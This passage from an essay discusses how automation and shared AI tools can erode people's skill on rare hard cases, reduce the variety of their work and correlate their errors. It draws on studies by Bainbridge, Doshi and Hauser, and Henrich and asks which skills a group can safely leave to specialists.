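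Overall results can improve even as people get worse at the hard cases. For example, an operator at a chemical plant might handle 1,000 events a year, 990 of them routine and 10 hard. Working by hand, she makes 20 mistakes on the routine events and 1 on the hard ones. A machine then handles every routine event correctly, but she gets so out of practice that she makes 4 mistakes on the hard ones. Total mistakes fall from 21 to 4. The plant is still worse off if a mistake on a hard event does more than about seven times as much damage as a routine one, and it could easily do a thousand times as much.

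Bainbridge suggested that operators practise on simulators or run the process by hand for a short time each shift. A group can also pool its rare cases. If 100 hospitals each see ten difficult scans a year, they can send all 1,000 to a few specialists, who then get more practice than anyone had before. Pooling works when a case can wait, but it doesn't help a pilot whose instruments have failed or an operator with two minutes to stop a reaction.

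### When everyone asks the same tool

People who know different things are useful to one another partly because they make different suggestions and mistakes. A shared tool can reduce this variety. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, 293 people wrote short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. The 600 evaluators rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports similar findings for brainstorming. It also reports that in three studies, each essay written by a person added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as one written by GPT-4.

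Writers can avoid some of this loss of variety. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) finds that people who go back and forth with an AI gradually move away from its first suggestions and recover much, but not all, of the lost variety. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Jo and Raghavan in which rewarding originality led writers to copy fewer suggestions word for word. Their texts became more varied as a result, though still less varied than texts written without AI. So the loss depends partly on people's incentives, and many office workers have more reason to finish a report quickly than to make it original.

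There is some evidence of a similar pattern in science. Riva and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers. It found that scientists who adopted AI tools published more and got more citations, while research that used AI concentrated on topics with plenty of data. The analysis covers several generations of AI and can't isolate the effect of chatbots. Scientists already interested in data-rich topics may also have been the first to find AI useful.

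Similar mistakes can do more harm than similar stories. Suppose three editors check a manuscript, and each independently misses 20 per cent of the errors. Together they miss only 0.8 per cent, or 8 errors in every 1,000. If all three start using an AI system that misses 10 per cent, and simply accept what it finds, each editor misses half as many errors as before. But they now all miss the same ones, so the group misses 100 in every 1,000, more than twelve times as many as before.

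Variety also helps a group keep its skills in Henrich's model, because an unusual learner occasionally does better than the person she copied. If a shared tool halved the spread β in the easier canoe skill, from 2 to 1, and left α at 10, the group would need about 12,400 learners to keep the skill, instead of 83. If the tool taught people so well that it halved α too, 83 would still be enough. To tell whether a group using AI would keep its skills, researchers would therefore have to measure both how much AI makes people's work more alike and how much it helps them learn from one another. The story-writing experiments weren't designed to measure the second.

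### What a group can afford to forget

A group can safely lose a skill if it can get it back before the loss does much harm. Hardly anyone needs to work out square roots by hand, because calculators rarely all fail at once. If they did, people could relearn the method from a textbook in an afternoon. Nor do people need to remember telephone numbers, as long as somebody keeps a list.

A group can leave many other skills to a few specialists, as long as everyone else remembers who they are. It needs more than one for each skill, in case someone leaves. If each specialist has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year, a firm with a single specialist will lose the skill about once every ten years. If it has three and their decisions are unrelated, the chance that all of them leave in the same year is one in a thousand. But Henrich's model suggests that a group may need many learners to end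 up with three good specialists, and beginners usually start on the routine work that machines take over first. To keep producing experts, an employer may have to pay people to practise on work that a machine could do more cheaply.

Some of these specialists should also form their own judgement before they see the tool's answer, so that they don't all repeat its mistakes. And some people in every field need to keep investigating problems and publishing what they find, at least where AI can't yet produce reliable new knowledge. Few employers have much reason to pay for this research, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

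Noticing that something is wrong is the hardest skill to leave to specialists, because they see only the cases that somebody sends them. If a nurse doesn't realise that the dose on her screen is ten times too high, an excellent pharmacist elsewhere in the hospital can't help.
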